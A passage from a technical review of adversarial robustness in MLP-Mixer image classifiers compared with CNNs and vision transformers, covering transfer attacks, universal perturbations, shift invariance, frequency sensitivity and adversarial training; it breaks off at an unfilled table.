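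Gao and colleagues report that MLP networks are much easier to fool than CNNs when the attacker cannot see the weights, and attribute this to the MLP layers these networks share with ViTs. Whether this holds for the Mixer depends on the attack. With the standard momentum attack, adversarial examples made on the four transformers fool ResNet-50 on roughly 33% to 39% of images, Mixer-B/16 on roughly 28% to 37%, and ResMLP-24 on 43% to 55%. The Mixer is about as vulnerable as ResNet-50 to this attack, whereas Benz and colleagues found it clearly more vulnerable to examples made on ViTs.

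The new attack does fool the MLP models more often than the convolutional ResNet-50. With momentum added and ConViT-B, a transformer with some convolution-like attention, as the source, it fools ResNet-50 on about 49% of images, Mixer-B/16 on 66% and ResMLP-24 on 80%. Without momentum, it fools the Mixer on 65% of images from the same source, compared with about 62% for PNA, an earlier attack that skips attention when it computes the gradient. Gao and colleagues' claim that their attack almost doubles the fooling rate on the Mixer with this source therefore holds against most of their baselines, but not against PNA.

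## Can one fixed perturbation fool a Mixer on almost every image?

In the one published test, Benz and colleagues computed universal adversarial perturbations (UAPs) on eight networks with a budget of 10/255, and every one fooled both Mixers on more than 95% of the images. ViTs and ResNets were highly vulnerable only to UAPs made on themselves. Mixers look less fragile in every other comparison, and the result is hard to reconcile with the other measurements in the same paper. It rests on a single table, and no replication on a Mixer or a similar network is known.

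### How to compute a universal perturbation

To compute a UAP, an attacker searches for one δ that raises the loss on a collection of images. The original 2017 method ran DeepFool on one image after another. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) replaced this in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* with the usual procedure for training a neural network, but updated the perturbation instead of the weights.

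The algorithm starts with δ = 0. In each iteration it draws a random batch of images, adds δ to all of them, and averages the gradient of the loss over the batch. It then updates δ with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each colour value, and rescales δ to the budget. For untargeted attacks, the loss to be lowered is

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta) = \max\Big(z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

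where z_y and the z_i are again the scores of the correct and the other classes, here computed on x + δ. The loss is positive while the network still classifies the image correctly. Once a wrong class leads by κ, the loss stays constant and the image stops contributing to the gradient, so later updates depend on the images that δ doesn't yet fool.

The rescaling divides δ by its largest entry and multiplies it by ε, whereas PGD clips each value separately. After rescaling, at least one colour value is exactly at the limit, but the others can be much smaller, so the budget alone doesn't determine a UAP's typical size.

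In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues aimed for a chosen wrong label and used 1,000 iterations of 32 images. Their untargeted version fooled five CNNs on 88.9% to 96.2% of images. It fooled ResNet-152 on 90.1% of images, compared with 84.0% for the 2017 method.

Benz and colleagues give the image size (224 × 224) and the budget, but not the number of iterations, the loss, or the images they used to compute the perturbations. If those images included the test images, the white-box success rates would be somewhat too high. The omission matters less for UAPs transferred from other networks.

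### The results

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent on the 1,000 competition images. The columns on the right group the UAPs by the family of the network that produced them, excluding UAPs produced by the target itself. Clean error is the ASR without any attack.

| Target | Clean error | UAP made on the target | Made on ViTs | Made on Mixers | Made on ResNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
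| ViT-B/16 | 9.3 | 93.9 | 42.1 | 15.2–16.6 | 11.8–13.5 |
| ViT-L/16 | 10.7 | 84.8 | 32.7 | 13.7–14.9 | 11.6–12.1 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 13.8 | 98.6 | 95.6–95.7 | 96.3 | 95.3–95.7 |
| Mixer-L/16 | 20.0 | 98.9 | 95.6–96.0 | 96.7 | 95.6–95.7 |
| ResNet-18 | 16.3 | 93.7 | 41.6–46.4 | 38.7–43.3 | 46.8–63.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 7.0 | 91.9 | 31.7–37.2 | 26.0–30.6 | 46.6–63.3 |
| ResNet-18, SWSL | 9.6 | 91.2 | 39.0–43.3 | 30.3–35.4 | 50.4–66.2 |
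| ResNet-50, SWSL | 3.7 | 87.1 | 21.2–29.2 | 15.5–19.6 | 46.1–57.0 |

When the attacker has the weights, every network is vulnerable. The Mixers are fooled most often, on 98.6% and 98.9% of images, but the rates for ViT-B/16 and three of the ResNets also exceed 90%. Counting only images the network classified correctly beforehand makes little difference. UAPs make the Mixers misclassify 98% to 99% of those images, the ViTs 83% to 93% and the ResNets 87% to 92%.

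UAPs made on ResNets overturn about 95% of the Mixers' correct answers but only 1% to 5% of the ViTs'. Benz and colleagues call the Mixer "extremely vulnerable" to UAPs and write that they have no clear explanation for this.

### What is odd about the Mixer results

The success rate on Mixers hardly depends on which network the UAP came from. Across the six source networks that aren't Mixers, the rate on Mixer-B/16 ranges from 95.3% to 95.7%. On ResNet-50, it ranges from 26.0% to 63.3% across sources.

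An attacker also gains very little from having the Mixer's weights. A UAP made on Mixer-B/16 fools it only 2.3 percentage points more often than one made on Mixer-L/16, and 3.3 points more often than the least effective UAP in the table. For every other network, the UAP made on that network beats the best transferred one by at least 25 points.

ResNet adversarial examples made separately for each image fool the Mixers on only 24% to 36% of images, even with the larger budget of 16/255. UAPs from the same ResNets have fooling rates 60 to 72 percentage points higher. This is the most puzzling comparison, because an attack that can adapt to each image should normally do better than one that can't.

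That rule has exceptions in the same data. UAPs made on ViT-B/16 fool all four ResNets 5 to 11 points more often than image-specific examples made on it, even though the UAPs have a smaller budget. This may be because the image-specific attack took only seven steps, and because a perturbation that works on many images depends less on the details of one network. The gain is still far smaller than one of 60 to 72 points.

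The Mixers also cope reasonably well with ordinary image damage. Benz and colleagues tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. Mixer-B/16 averaged 47.0% accuracy and ResNet-50 averaged 39.2%, although their accuracy on clean validation images was almost the same. Mixer-L/16 averaged 40.5%. These averages can hide a weakness to one kind of corruption, such as Gaussian noise, because a network that otherwise scored 47% would lose only about three points by failing completely on one of the 15.

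Mixer-B/16 still classifies 43 to 47 of the 1,000 images correctly under UAPs from non-Mixer networks, well above the one or so expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes.

### What the perturbations look like

Benz and colleagues also published amplified pictures of the UAPs. The UAPs made on ViTs and Mixers show a tile pattern, which the researchers attribute to these models dividing the image into patches. All patches share one projection, so a pattern that works in one tile tends to work in others.

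The Mixers' UAPs are also less locally smooth than those made on ViTs and CNNs, meaning that the changes to neighbouring pixels differ more. ViT-L/16, the network with the lowest white-box rate, has the smoothest pattern. Benz and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and did not measure it.

The roughness can't explain the transfer results, whatever its cause, because UAPs made on ResNets and ViTs are smoother and yet fool the Mixers almost as often. An explanation has to start from how a Mixer responds to perturbations made on other models.

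### Later studies of universal perturbations

Later research on UAPs has mostly studied CNNs and transformers. *FG-UAP* (2022) reports fooling rates of 83.5% to 92.5% on three sizes of DeiT and 95.4% to 96.4% on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 when the attacker uses the target's weights. These rates broadly agree with Benz and colleagues' white-box results for ViTs and ResNets. *TRM-UAP* (2023) computes perturbations from the activations of convolution layers, without training images, and tests their transfer between CNNs.

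Transfer rates near 95% between unrelated networks would be unusually high even for newer methods. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) computes UAPs on AlexNet, an early CNN, that fool four other CNNs on 38.9% to 68.2% of images. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found rates of 35% to 83% between different CNNs, with the highest between VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have nearly the same architecture.

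A network's vulnerability also usually varies with the UAP. In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), a vision transformer trained without labels by a method called MoCo kept 72.6% accuracy under one UAP but 1.2% under another, which was computed without any images. A transformer can therefore collapse as completely as the Mixers did, but not under every UAP.

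The Maxwell's demon attack computes a separate perturbation for each image, so the paper that proposed it doesn't provide a second measurement of Mixer or ResMLP under a universal attack.

### Three possible explanations

#### Mixers are sensitive to any pattern of this size

A Mixer may break down whenever a large enough regular pattern covers the image. The source of the UAP would then hardly matter, as the table shows. This is conceivable because Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-Box Attack*, found that repetitive patterns made without any optimization can fool deep networks.

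The main objection to this explanation comes from the image-specific results, because those perturbations also cover the whole image and have a budget 1.6 times as large. The explanation can hold only if UAPs have some property that image-specific perturbations lack, such as regularity or a larger typical change per pixel. The smaller UAP budget doesn't rule out a larger typical change, because a seven-step attack may leave many pixels far below its limit of 16/255.

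Zhang and colleagues compared the 1,000 class scores that VGG-19, a CNN, gives an image before and after a disturbance. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 (25.5/255) had little effect, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.91. With a universal perturbation limited to 10/255 and aimed at the label "sea lion", the correlation was close to zero, and the scores instead resembled those VGG-19 gives the perturbation alone. They concluded that universal perturbations act as features in their own right and that images behave like noise beside them. The example uses one image and one CNN, so a Mixer could behave differently.

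#### Fixed mixing weights carry the pattern through

The patch projection is linear, so adding δ to an image adds a fixed table V to the table X of patches and channels. If we leave out layer normalization, the first token-mixing step computes

$$W_1(X + V)_{*,i} = W_1 X_{*,i} + W_1 V_{*,i}$$

Since W₁ doesn't change with the image, the last term doesn't either. An attacker who finds a V that W₁ amplifies can therefore push the hidden units in the same direction on every image. In a ViT, the attention weights change with the image, so the effect of a fixed V is less predictable.

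This could help explain why UAPs made on Mixers are so effective against them, but it doesn't explain why transferred UAPs work. A perturbation made on a ResNet contains no information about W₁, and the equation doesn't imply that W₁ amplifies arbitrary patterns. Convolutions also apply fixed weights to every image, but ResNets resist most transferred UAPs. Fixed weights could explain the transferred UAPs only if the Mixers' learned weights amplified almost any universal pattern, which is close to the first explanation.

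The survey *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* argues that token mixing is more flexible than convolution or attention and carries a greater risk of overfitting. Overfitting could make the learned token-mixing weights behave badly, but nobody has shown that it makes Mixers generally vulnerable to UAPs.

#### Something went wrong in the evaluation

An error in how the UAP test code handled the Mixers could also explain the flat results. If the code misclassified about 95% of images for the Mixers even without a perturbation, all transferred UAPs would score about 95%, and those made on Mixers slightly more. The published table has no row for unperturbed images, so it can't be used to rule this out. The clean accuracies of 86.2% and 80.0% come from the white-box experiments, which may have used different code.

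Any error would have to be specific to the UAP experiment, because the Mixers behave normally in the image-specific transfer test. It would also have to affect both Mixers but not the ViTs or ResNets. Images of the wrong size are an unlikely cause, because the token-mixing weights fit only one number of patches and the program would crash.

A mismatch in colour scaling might explain differences in clean accuracy between studies. It would also enlarge the perturbation by a factor of about 2.2, making a UAP equivalent to one of about 22/255. This alone may not be enough to raise the fooling rate to 95%, since image-specific ResNet examples at 16/255 fool at most 36% of images.

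The tile pattern doesn't rule out an error either. It shows that the gradients came from a network that divides images into patches, but a Mixer that received badly scaled images would produce tiles too. Still, there is no direct evidence of an error, and the strange result may be a real property of the new architecture.

### Experiments that would separate them

A few tests that take little compute would distinguish between the explanations. The table lists the success rate on Mixer-B/16 that each explanation predicts. The predictions for an evaluation error assume that the error also affects unperturbed images.

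| Test | Sensitive to any pattern | Fixed mixing weights | Evaluation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 13.8% | 13.8% | About 95% |
| Random signs, every colour value changed by 10/255 | High, unless the pattern must be regular | Much lower than 95% | About 95% |
| Stripes or checkerboards at 10/255 | About 95% | Much lower than 95% | About 95% |
| Mixer-made UAP with its patches shuffled | About 95% | Lower than before shuffling | About 95% |
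| UAPs at budgets from 0 to 10/255 | Gradual rise | Gradual rise, faster for Mixer-made UAPs | Flat |
| Same images in independent code | About 95% | About 95% | Much lower |

The most important control is random-sign noise, which raises or lowers each colour value by 10/255 at random. This noise has the largest l2 norm that the budget allows, about 15.2. A real UAP probably has a smaller l2 norm, so researchers should also test noise that matches it. Without such a control, they cannot tell how much of any success rate comes from the design of the perturbation. This is also true for ResNets, where noise alone may account for some of the 26% to 46% success rates that UAPs from ViTs and Mixers achieve against ResNet-18 and ResNet-50.

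Shuffling the tiles of a UAP tests whether their position matters. Each patch position has its own column of weights in W₁, so shuffling changes the term W₁V but not the size of the perturbation or the content of each tile. Shifting the UAP by 16 pixels does much the same, and a shift of 8 pixels would also misalign its tiles with the Mixer's patches. These tests should also use budgets of perhaps 2/255 to 5/255, because at 10/255 all of the success rates are so close to 100% that a loss of effectiveness could go unnoticed.

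Benz and colleagues report only success rates, but the predicted labels would provide further evidence without extra experiments. Zhang and colleagues (2021) note that an untargeted UAP usually drives most images to one dominant label. If UAPs from six different networks all drove a Mixer to the same label, the cause would probably lie in the Mixer or its evaluation. Different dominant labels would suggest that the Mixer responds to the content of each perturbation.

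To check the pipeline, a researcher can save the perturbed images as 8-bit files and run them, along with the image-specific ResNet examples, through a separate implementation of the Mixer. A change of 10/255 is ten grey levels, so rounding would hardly weaken it. If the ResNet examples again fool the Mixer on 24% to 36% of images while the UAPs fool it on 95%, an evaluation error is very unlikely. Benz and colleagues link to a code repository in their abstract, which would be the natural place to look for differences between the two experiments.

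## Why might a Mixer be more or less fragile than a convolutional network?

Researchers have proposed several reasons why CNNs are easier to fool than ViTs, mostly without testing a Mixer. These include that a CNN gives nearly the same answer wherever an object appears in the image, relies heavily on fine detail, and lacks parts common to newer networks, such as patches and layer normalization. None of these explanations fits all of the Mixer results. Patch size fits best, but this is still a guess because the main comparisons include only Mixers with 16-pixel patches.

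### Shift invariance

A classifier is shift invariant if moving the image doesn't change its answer. A CNN comes close, because it applies the same weights at every position and averages over positions at the end. Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) argue in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that this useful property also makes CNNs easier to fool. Their proof concerns a two-class linear classifier and circular shifts, where pixels pushed off one edge return at the opposite edge.

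Suppose a linear classifier puts every shifted copy of an image on the same side of its boundary. The average of those copies must lie on that side too, and the average is a uniform grey image with the same mean brightness as the original. The classifier therefore has to separate uniform images, and brightness is all it can use. The gap between two images shrinks to the difference in

$$f_{dc}(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i$$

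where d is the number of pixels. Take one image with a single white dot on grey and another with a single black dot, with values of 1 and −1 on a background of 0. The images are 2 apart, so an attacker has to move one of them a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. If the classifier must be shift invariant, that distance falls to 1/√d, which is 1/224 for a 224 × 224 image with one colour channel. When Singla and colleagues trained real networks on the two dots, the distance was close to 1 for a fully connected network and about 1/√d for a CNN.

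They found the same tendency on real images. Their cleanest test used a network with one layer of 1,000 filters, each as large as the 28 × 28 handwritten digits it classified. Without padding, a filter fits in only one place, so the layer is fully connected. Circular padding lets the filter slide without changing the number of filter weights. The network gave shifted digits the same label 97.8% of the time with 28 pixels of padding, and 18.1% of the time without padding. The more shift-invariant versions were less robust to adversarial attack.

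Shift invariance doesn't always make a network less robust. On a synthetic task that Singla and colleagues built from sine and cosine waves, the CNN withstood perturbations about twice as large as the fully connected network did (0.272 against 0.129 in the smallest version). A shifted sine wave is a mixture of the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so shifting adds nothing new to a class. When the classes consisted of random vectors, shifting did add something new, and the CNN was much less robust (0.033 against 0.113). Shift invariance seems to reduce robustness when the shifted copies bring the classes closer together.

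#### The two-stripe task

Benz and colleagues tested the idea on a task with two images, one of a vertical black stripe on grey and the other of a horizontal stripe. They trained three small networks on it and measured the l2 length of the perturbations found by C&W and by DDN, another attack that looks for short perturbations.

| Network | Parameters | C&W, l2 length | DDN, l2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
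| CNN | 4.59 million | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected | 4.82 million | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 4.88 million | 27.82 | 59.99 |

C&W found shorter perturbations than the other attack on all three networks, so its lengths are the better estimates of robustness. By that measure, the CNN is half as robust as the other two, and the ViT is only slightly more robust than the fully connected network. The CNN's perturbations had stripes all over the image, as one would expect from a network that recognizes a stripe anywhere, while the fully connected network's had one stripe in the centre.

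The proof by Singla and colleagues doesn't cover this task. If the stripes are the same size, both images have the same mean brightness and a shift-invariant linear classifier could not separate them, so the CNN must be using its nonlinear layers. Benz and colleagues call the link between shift invariance and vulnerability "vague" and did not include a Mixer.

#### What a Mixer shares between positions

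A Mixer's channel-mixing MLPs treat every patch alike, so without token mixing, rearranging the patches would not change the network's output. The network would therefore be exactly invariant to circular shifts by any multiple of 16 pixels. The token-mixing MLP removes this invariance because it has separate weights for each position.

*Understanding MLP-Mixer as a Wide and Sparse MLP* (2023) describes the same structure by writing the table X as one long vector:

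$$\mathrm{vec}(W_1 X) = (I_C \otimes W_1)\,\mathrm{vec}(X)$$

In Mixer-B/16, the matrix on the right holds 768 copies of W₁ along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so only one entry in 768 can be nonzero. Token mixing is a very wide fully connected layer with most of its connections removed.

If shift invariance were the main cause of fragility, a Mixer should be harder to fool than a CNN, and the white-box results match this prediction. A Mixer should also be at least as hard to fool as a ViT, which learns about position only from its embeddings, but the ViT comparisons don't consistently show this.

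Networks can also learn during training to ignore shifts. Singla and colleagues measured how often a network gives two shifted versions of a photograph the same label. The rate was 83.5% for ViT-B/16, and 87.2% and 88.3% for two ResNets pretrained on the same data. The ViT was more robust to attack, as the argument implies, but a gap of four or five points is a weak explanation for a large difference in robustness.

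*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) measured how much slight movements of the image change the outputs of hundreds of pretrained networks, and found that trained ViTs and Mixers often handle translation more consistently than CNNs do. This counts against the shift-invariance argument, which says CNNs are more fragile because they respond more consistently to shifts. However, the Lie derivative measures the effect of tiny shifts, while the proof requires invariance to every circular shift, so a Mixer could ignore a shift of one pixel and still react to a shift of 50.

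### Reliance on fine detail

Any image is a sum of patterns that vary slowly across it (low frequencies) and patterns that vary quickly (high frequencies), such as edges and fine texture. Shao and colleagues argue that ViTs are harder to fool because they learn fewer high-frequency features. To test this, they ran PGD, kept only some frequencies of the resulting perturbation, and added what was left to the original image:

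$$x_{freq} = \mathrm{IDCT}\big(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{pgd} - x_0) \odot M\big) + x_0$$

DCT is the discrete cosine transform, which splits a perturbation into frequencies, and IDCT reverses it. M is a mask of zeros and ones. The low-pass mask keeps a 32 × 32 block of the 224 × 224 coefficients (2%), and the high-pass mask keeps 192 × 192 (73%). The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

| Network | High-pass, 0.255/255 | High-pass, 0.765/255 | High-pass, 2.55/255 | Low-pass, 2.55/255 |
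|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 66.3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 55.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 56.6 | 32.5 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 53.1 | 24.4 | 6.8 | 76.4 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 47.7 | 17.1 | 3.3 | 59.0 |

At 2.55/255, the low-frequency part of the perturbation does similar damage to the Mixer, the ViT and the ResNet. Under the high-frequency part, the ViT still classifies a third of the images correctly, while the accuracy of the Mixer and the ResNet falls to nearly zero. Sensitivity to high frequencies alone does not explain how fragile a network is. The Mixer and the ResNet are similarly sensitive to them, yet under AutoAttack at 0.255/255 the Mixer keeps more than twice as much accuracy as the ResNet.

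This contradiction is weaker at smaller budgets. At 0.765/255, the Mixer's high-pass accuracy is almost twice the ResNet's and falls between those of the ResNet and the ViT, roughly matching its rank in overall robustness. The Mixer and the ResNet nearly tie at 2.55/255 partly because neither has much accuracy left to lose. Frequency may therefore explain part of the Mixer's lead over the ResNet. It explains much less of the Mixer's lead over ConvNeXt, which is 18.6 points under AutoAttack at 0.255/255, while the two differ by only 3.5 points in the high-pass test.

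Shao and colleagues filtered the perturbation after PGD had finished, so they didn't look for the worst perturbation within each band. The ViT may do well in the high-pass test because PGD put little of its perturbation into high frequencies and the filter removed most of the attack. The Mixer and ConvNeXt rows may also not be comparable with the others, because the AutoAttack results mixed into the full-pass column may also appear in their filtered columns.

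#### Filtering the images

Benz and colleagues filtered images to see which frequencies each network relies on. When they removed high frequencies, which carry fine detail, CNNs lost accuracy more sharply than ViTs and Mixers, although Mixers lost it more sharply than ViTs at intermediate filter settings. When they removed low frequencies, ViTs lost the most accuracy. From both results, they concluded that Mixers behave more like CNNs than like ViTs. A network that relies on fine detail for its normal predictions might be easy to fool through fine detail, but the experiment didn't include an attack to test this.

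*Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) found that a small Mixer, like ResNets, became significantly more robust when trained on images blurred to mimic the loss of fidelity in human peripheral vision. This fits the idea that attacks on both kinds of network exploit fine detail in images, but it doesn't explain why one kind would be more fragile.

#### Why convolutions favour high frequencies

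*Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2020) traces CNNs' preference for high frequencies to small filters with shared weights. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a pattern confined to a few pixels can't also be confined to a narrow band of frequencies, so a small filter necessarily spreads into high ones. The journal version, *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias* (Caro, Ju and colleagues, 2024), confirms that the share of high-frequency energy in the learned weights falls as the filters grow. Networks with small filters but no weight sharing behaved differently from CNNs, so both properties matter.

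Another experiment added a faint signal that revealed the class to each image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the signal was in the high frequencies, a three-layer network with small convolutions reached 98.5% accuracy, while a three-layer fully connected network reached only 41.2%. The small convolutions made the network far better at finding fine patterns that predict the label.

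A Mixer has no small overlapping filters, and the 2024 paper lists MLP-style networks, along with ViTs, as ways to reduce the high-frequency bias. But the Mixer did worse in the high-pass test than this theory would suggest. ViT-B/16 has the same patches, so the difference between the two models must come from something other than the patches, perhaps token mixing or the ViT's pretraining on ImageNet-21K.

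Caro and colleagues also report in their 2020 abstract that avoiding convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias of the perturbations "but not the overall susceptibility to attacks". A Mixer could therefore be harder to fool than a CNN even if the perturbations that fool them have similar frequencies, or just as easy to fool if the frequencies differ.

### Parts that Mixers share with other networks

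Mixers and ViTs both cut the image into patches, use GELU instead of the more abrupt ReLU activation, and use layer normalization instead of batch normalization. ConvNeXt, a CNN with all of these features, is a useful test. Shao and colleagues conclude from its results that such changes help close the gap between CNNs and ViTs, and note that the Mixer makes similar changes.

Under PGD at 0.255/255, ConvNeXt-S is more robust than ResNet50-32x4d and less robust than ViT-B/16, but most of its lead over the ResNet disappears under AutoAttack. The table compares seven networks by their parts.

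| Network | Patches | Normalization and activation | How information moves between positions | AutoAttack, 0.255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-32x4d | None | Batch norm, ReLU | Small convolutions | 13.2 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 4 pixels | Layer norm, GELU | Larger convolutions | 15.9 |
| Swin-S/4 | 4 pixels | Layer norm, GELU | Attention within windows | 7.9 |
| T2T-ViT-14 | Small, overlapping | Layer norm, GELU | Attention | 12.9 |
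| DeiT-S/16 | 16 pixels | Layer norm, GELU | Attention | 30.2 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 16 pixels | Layer norm, GELU | Token-mixing MLP | 34.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 16 pixels | Layer norm, GELU | Attention | 39.8 |

ConvNeXt's lead over the ResNet is 2.7 points, less than two standard errors. VGG16, an older CNN with none of the newer parts, scores 16.7%. Layer normalization and GELU are therefore not enough to make a network as robust as the Mixer. Adding attention isn't enough either, since Swin and T2T-ViT have all three and are no more robust than the ResNet, and it isn't necessary, since the Mixer doesn't use it.

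The three networks with 16-pixel patches are the most robust in the table. Other results also suggest that larger patches may help. In RobustART, ViT-B/32, with patches twice as wide, was among the most robust networks, while Swin was less robust than ViTs and DeiTs. Caro and colleagues found that perturbations for ViTs with smaller patches have more high-frequency energy. Their argument about filter size may also apply to patch projection, which is in effect a convolution with a large filter applied to non-overlapping patches.

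Either patch size or a constant grid could be responsible, because networks with 16-pixel patches also keep the same 14 × 14 grid throughout, whereas ResNets, ConvNeXt and Swin shrink theirs in stages. Training matters too, since DeiT-B and ViT-SAM-B/16 have the same size and patches but very different robustness under AutoAttack. Comparing Mixers that differ only in patch size would be a more direct test.

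#### Certified robustness

Attacks can show only that a network is fragile, whereas certification proves that no perturbation below a certain size will change the answer. Shao and colleagues used denoised randomized smoothing. They add random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, clean each copy with a second network (the denoiser), classify the results and take the most common label. If the probabilities of the two most common labels are p_A and p_B, no perturbation with an l2 norm below

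$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, 0.25 in this experiment, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the guaranteed radius is 0.32, which is the length of a perturbation that changes every colour value by about 0.21/255.

At a radius of 0.5, the method certifies correct answers on 39.7% of images for ViT-S/16, 34.8% for ConvNeXt-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. Here ConvNeXt does lie between the ResNet and the ViT. Shao and colleagues cite these results, along with the attacks, when they group the Mixer with ConvNeXt, but their certified results don't include a Mixer. The PGD and AutoAttack scores can't substitute for certified results, because a guarantee applies to the whole system of noise, denoiser and classifier.

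The denoisers also make it harder to attribute the differences to architecture. Each network had its own denoiser, and Shao and colleagues found the ResNets' denoisers harder to train. With noise and a denoiser but no attack, ViT-S/16 was 64.8% accurate and ResNet-50 was 47.8%. This 17-point gap is larger than the gap in certified accuracy at any radius in the study, so the ResNet may have scored lower because of its denoiser.

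### Changing one part at a time

Cheng, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *RBFormer*, changed individual parts of a ViT and a Mixer-style network, trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, and measured accuracy on clean images and under PGD. The table gives results without adversarial training, in percent. They call the block that turns the patch features into a prediction the "classifying MLP".

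| Change | Mixer, clean | Mixer, PGD at 1/255 | ViT, clean | ViT, PGD at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 40.0 | 85.7 | 57.1 |
| No layer normalization | 82.1 | 44.9 | 84.3 | 57.3 |
| No skip connections | 80.5 | 40.3 | 72.5 | 36.9 |
| Convolution in the patch embedding | 84.6 | 41.9 | 88.1 | 46.4 |
| Convolution in the classifying MLP | 85.0 | 55.2 | 87.4 | 59.8 |
| Both convolutions | 88.1 | 59.9 | 89.8 | 59.2 |

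Removing layer normalization made the Mixer slightly more robust, so layer normalization can't be the source of its resistance here. But in the version with both convolutions, removing it lowered the Mixer's robust accuracy by 10 points. The networks did not train successfully on ImageNet-1K without layer normalization, so this test can't determine its role in the larger models.

Convolution had opposite effects depending on where Cheng and colleagues put it. Adding it to the ViT's patch embedding cut robust accuracy by almost 11 points but raised clean accuracy. Shao and colleagues saw the same trade-off when convolutional layers came before the transformer blocks. The Mixer showed no such loss, and adding a convolution to its classifying MLP raised robust accuracy by 15 points. Convolution therefore doesn't in itself make a network fragile, which weakens any explanation based only on whether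 a network uses it.

Cheng and colleagues think convolutions help because they capture high frequencies, which is nearly the reverse of Shao and colleagues' view. Cheng's group reasons that high-frequency structure leads to harder adversarial examples during adversarial training. This can't explain the gains in the table, since the networks there had ordinary training.

The paper's results for the unmodified networks need some caution. Every entry at 2/255 and 3/255, and every AutoAttack entry, repeats a single pair of values from the adversarially trained models. Only the clean and 1/255 PGD results for the unmodified networks look usable, so the AutoAttack results can't confirm the gains over the baseline.

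### How the layers compute

A Mixer's depth seems to affect its robustness less than how its layers combine their inputs. *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning* (2024) compares CIFAR-10 Mixers with 2, 4 and 8 blocks. With standard layers, they keep 38.6%, 36.0% and 40.6% accuracy under PGD at 1/255. Replacing the layers with a modified, more robust version raises the 8-block Mixer's accuracy at 2/255 from 12.8% to 52.7%, and clean accuracy falls by less than a point. The modified network still alternates token and channel mixing, so that design alone doesn't determine how fragile a Mixer is.

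These gains were measured only with PGD. At a perturbation limit of 8/255, the modified 8-block Mixer has 20.6% accuracy, compared with 0.01% for the standard one. AutoAttack would be a better test of such a large improvement.

*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes a cause that all of these architectures could share. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features then overlap, so changing one also changes others, and an attacker can exploit this. The researchers repeated their experiments on a ResNet-50 and a Mixer, varying the width of a narrow layer, and concluded that the interference isn't specific to ViTs. Interference could therefore help explain why every architecture is vulnerable. Using it to explain why a Mixer is harder to fool than a ResNet would also require showing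 that the Mixer's features interfere less at comparable widths and accuracies.

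## Does adversarial training work as well for Mixers?

The usual remedy for a Mixer's fragility is adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images. This makes Mixers much more robust, but a plain recipe helps them less than it helps ViTs and leaves them less robust than ResNets. Most of this shortfall disappears when the training also uses the optimizer SAM (sharpness-aware minimization). The best adversarially trained Mixer then comes within about two points of the best ViT and ResNet in the same study.

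### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training puts the attacker's maximization inside the usual minimization over the weights:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The expectation is the average over the training images. For each batch, the training program attacks the current network to find a δ for each image in it, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. The weights change with every batch, so the program can't reuse old perturbations.

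Adversarial training with a 20-step PGD attack takes about 21 times as much compute as standard training, because each batch needs 20 forward and backward passes for the attack and one more for the weight update. A one-step attack only doubles the compute, but it finds weaker adversarial examples, so researchers test the finished network with a many-step attack.

Three studies from 2021 are relevant to Mixers. Tang and colleagues adversarially trained one Mixer as part of RobustART, and Chen, Hsieh and Gong trained three in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pretraining or Strong Data Augmentations*. Bai and colleagues trained no Mixer, but they changed one part of the training recipe at a time. Robust accuracies from different studies aren't comparable because the budgets differ so much.

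| Study | Attack during training | Training budget | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, attacked images only | PGD, 20 steps | 8/255 | Nine attacks, up to 8/255 |
| Tang and colleagues, half clean and half attacked | PGD | 16/255, or 0.5/255 in one experiment | Nine attacks, up to 8/255 |
| Chen and colleagues | One step from a random start | 2/255 | PGD, 10 steps, 2/255 |
| Bai and colleagues | One step | 4/255 | PGD and AutoAttack, 4/255 |

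### A Mixer and a ViT with the same recipe

The most direct comparison of a Mixer with a ViT comes from Tang and colleagues, who trained networks on batches with equal numbers of clean images and attacked versions of the same images. They call this half adversarial training. They otherwise used the same light recipe as for all 49 architectures. The table gives percentages. WCAR is the share of a network's correct answers that stay correct under all nine attacks, and the l-infinity attacks have budgets of 0.5/255 (small), 2/255 (middle) and 8/255 (large).

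| | ViT-B/16, ordinary | ViT-B/16, mixed batches | Mixer-B/16, ordinary | Mixer-B/16, mixed batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
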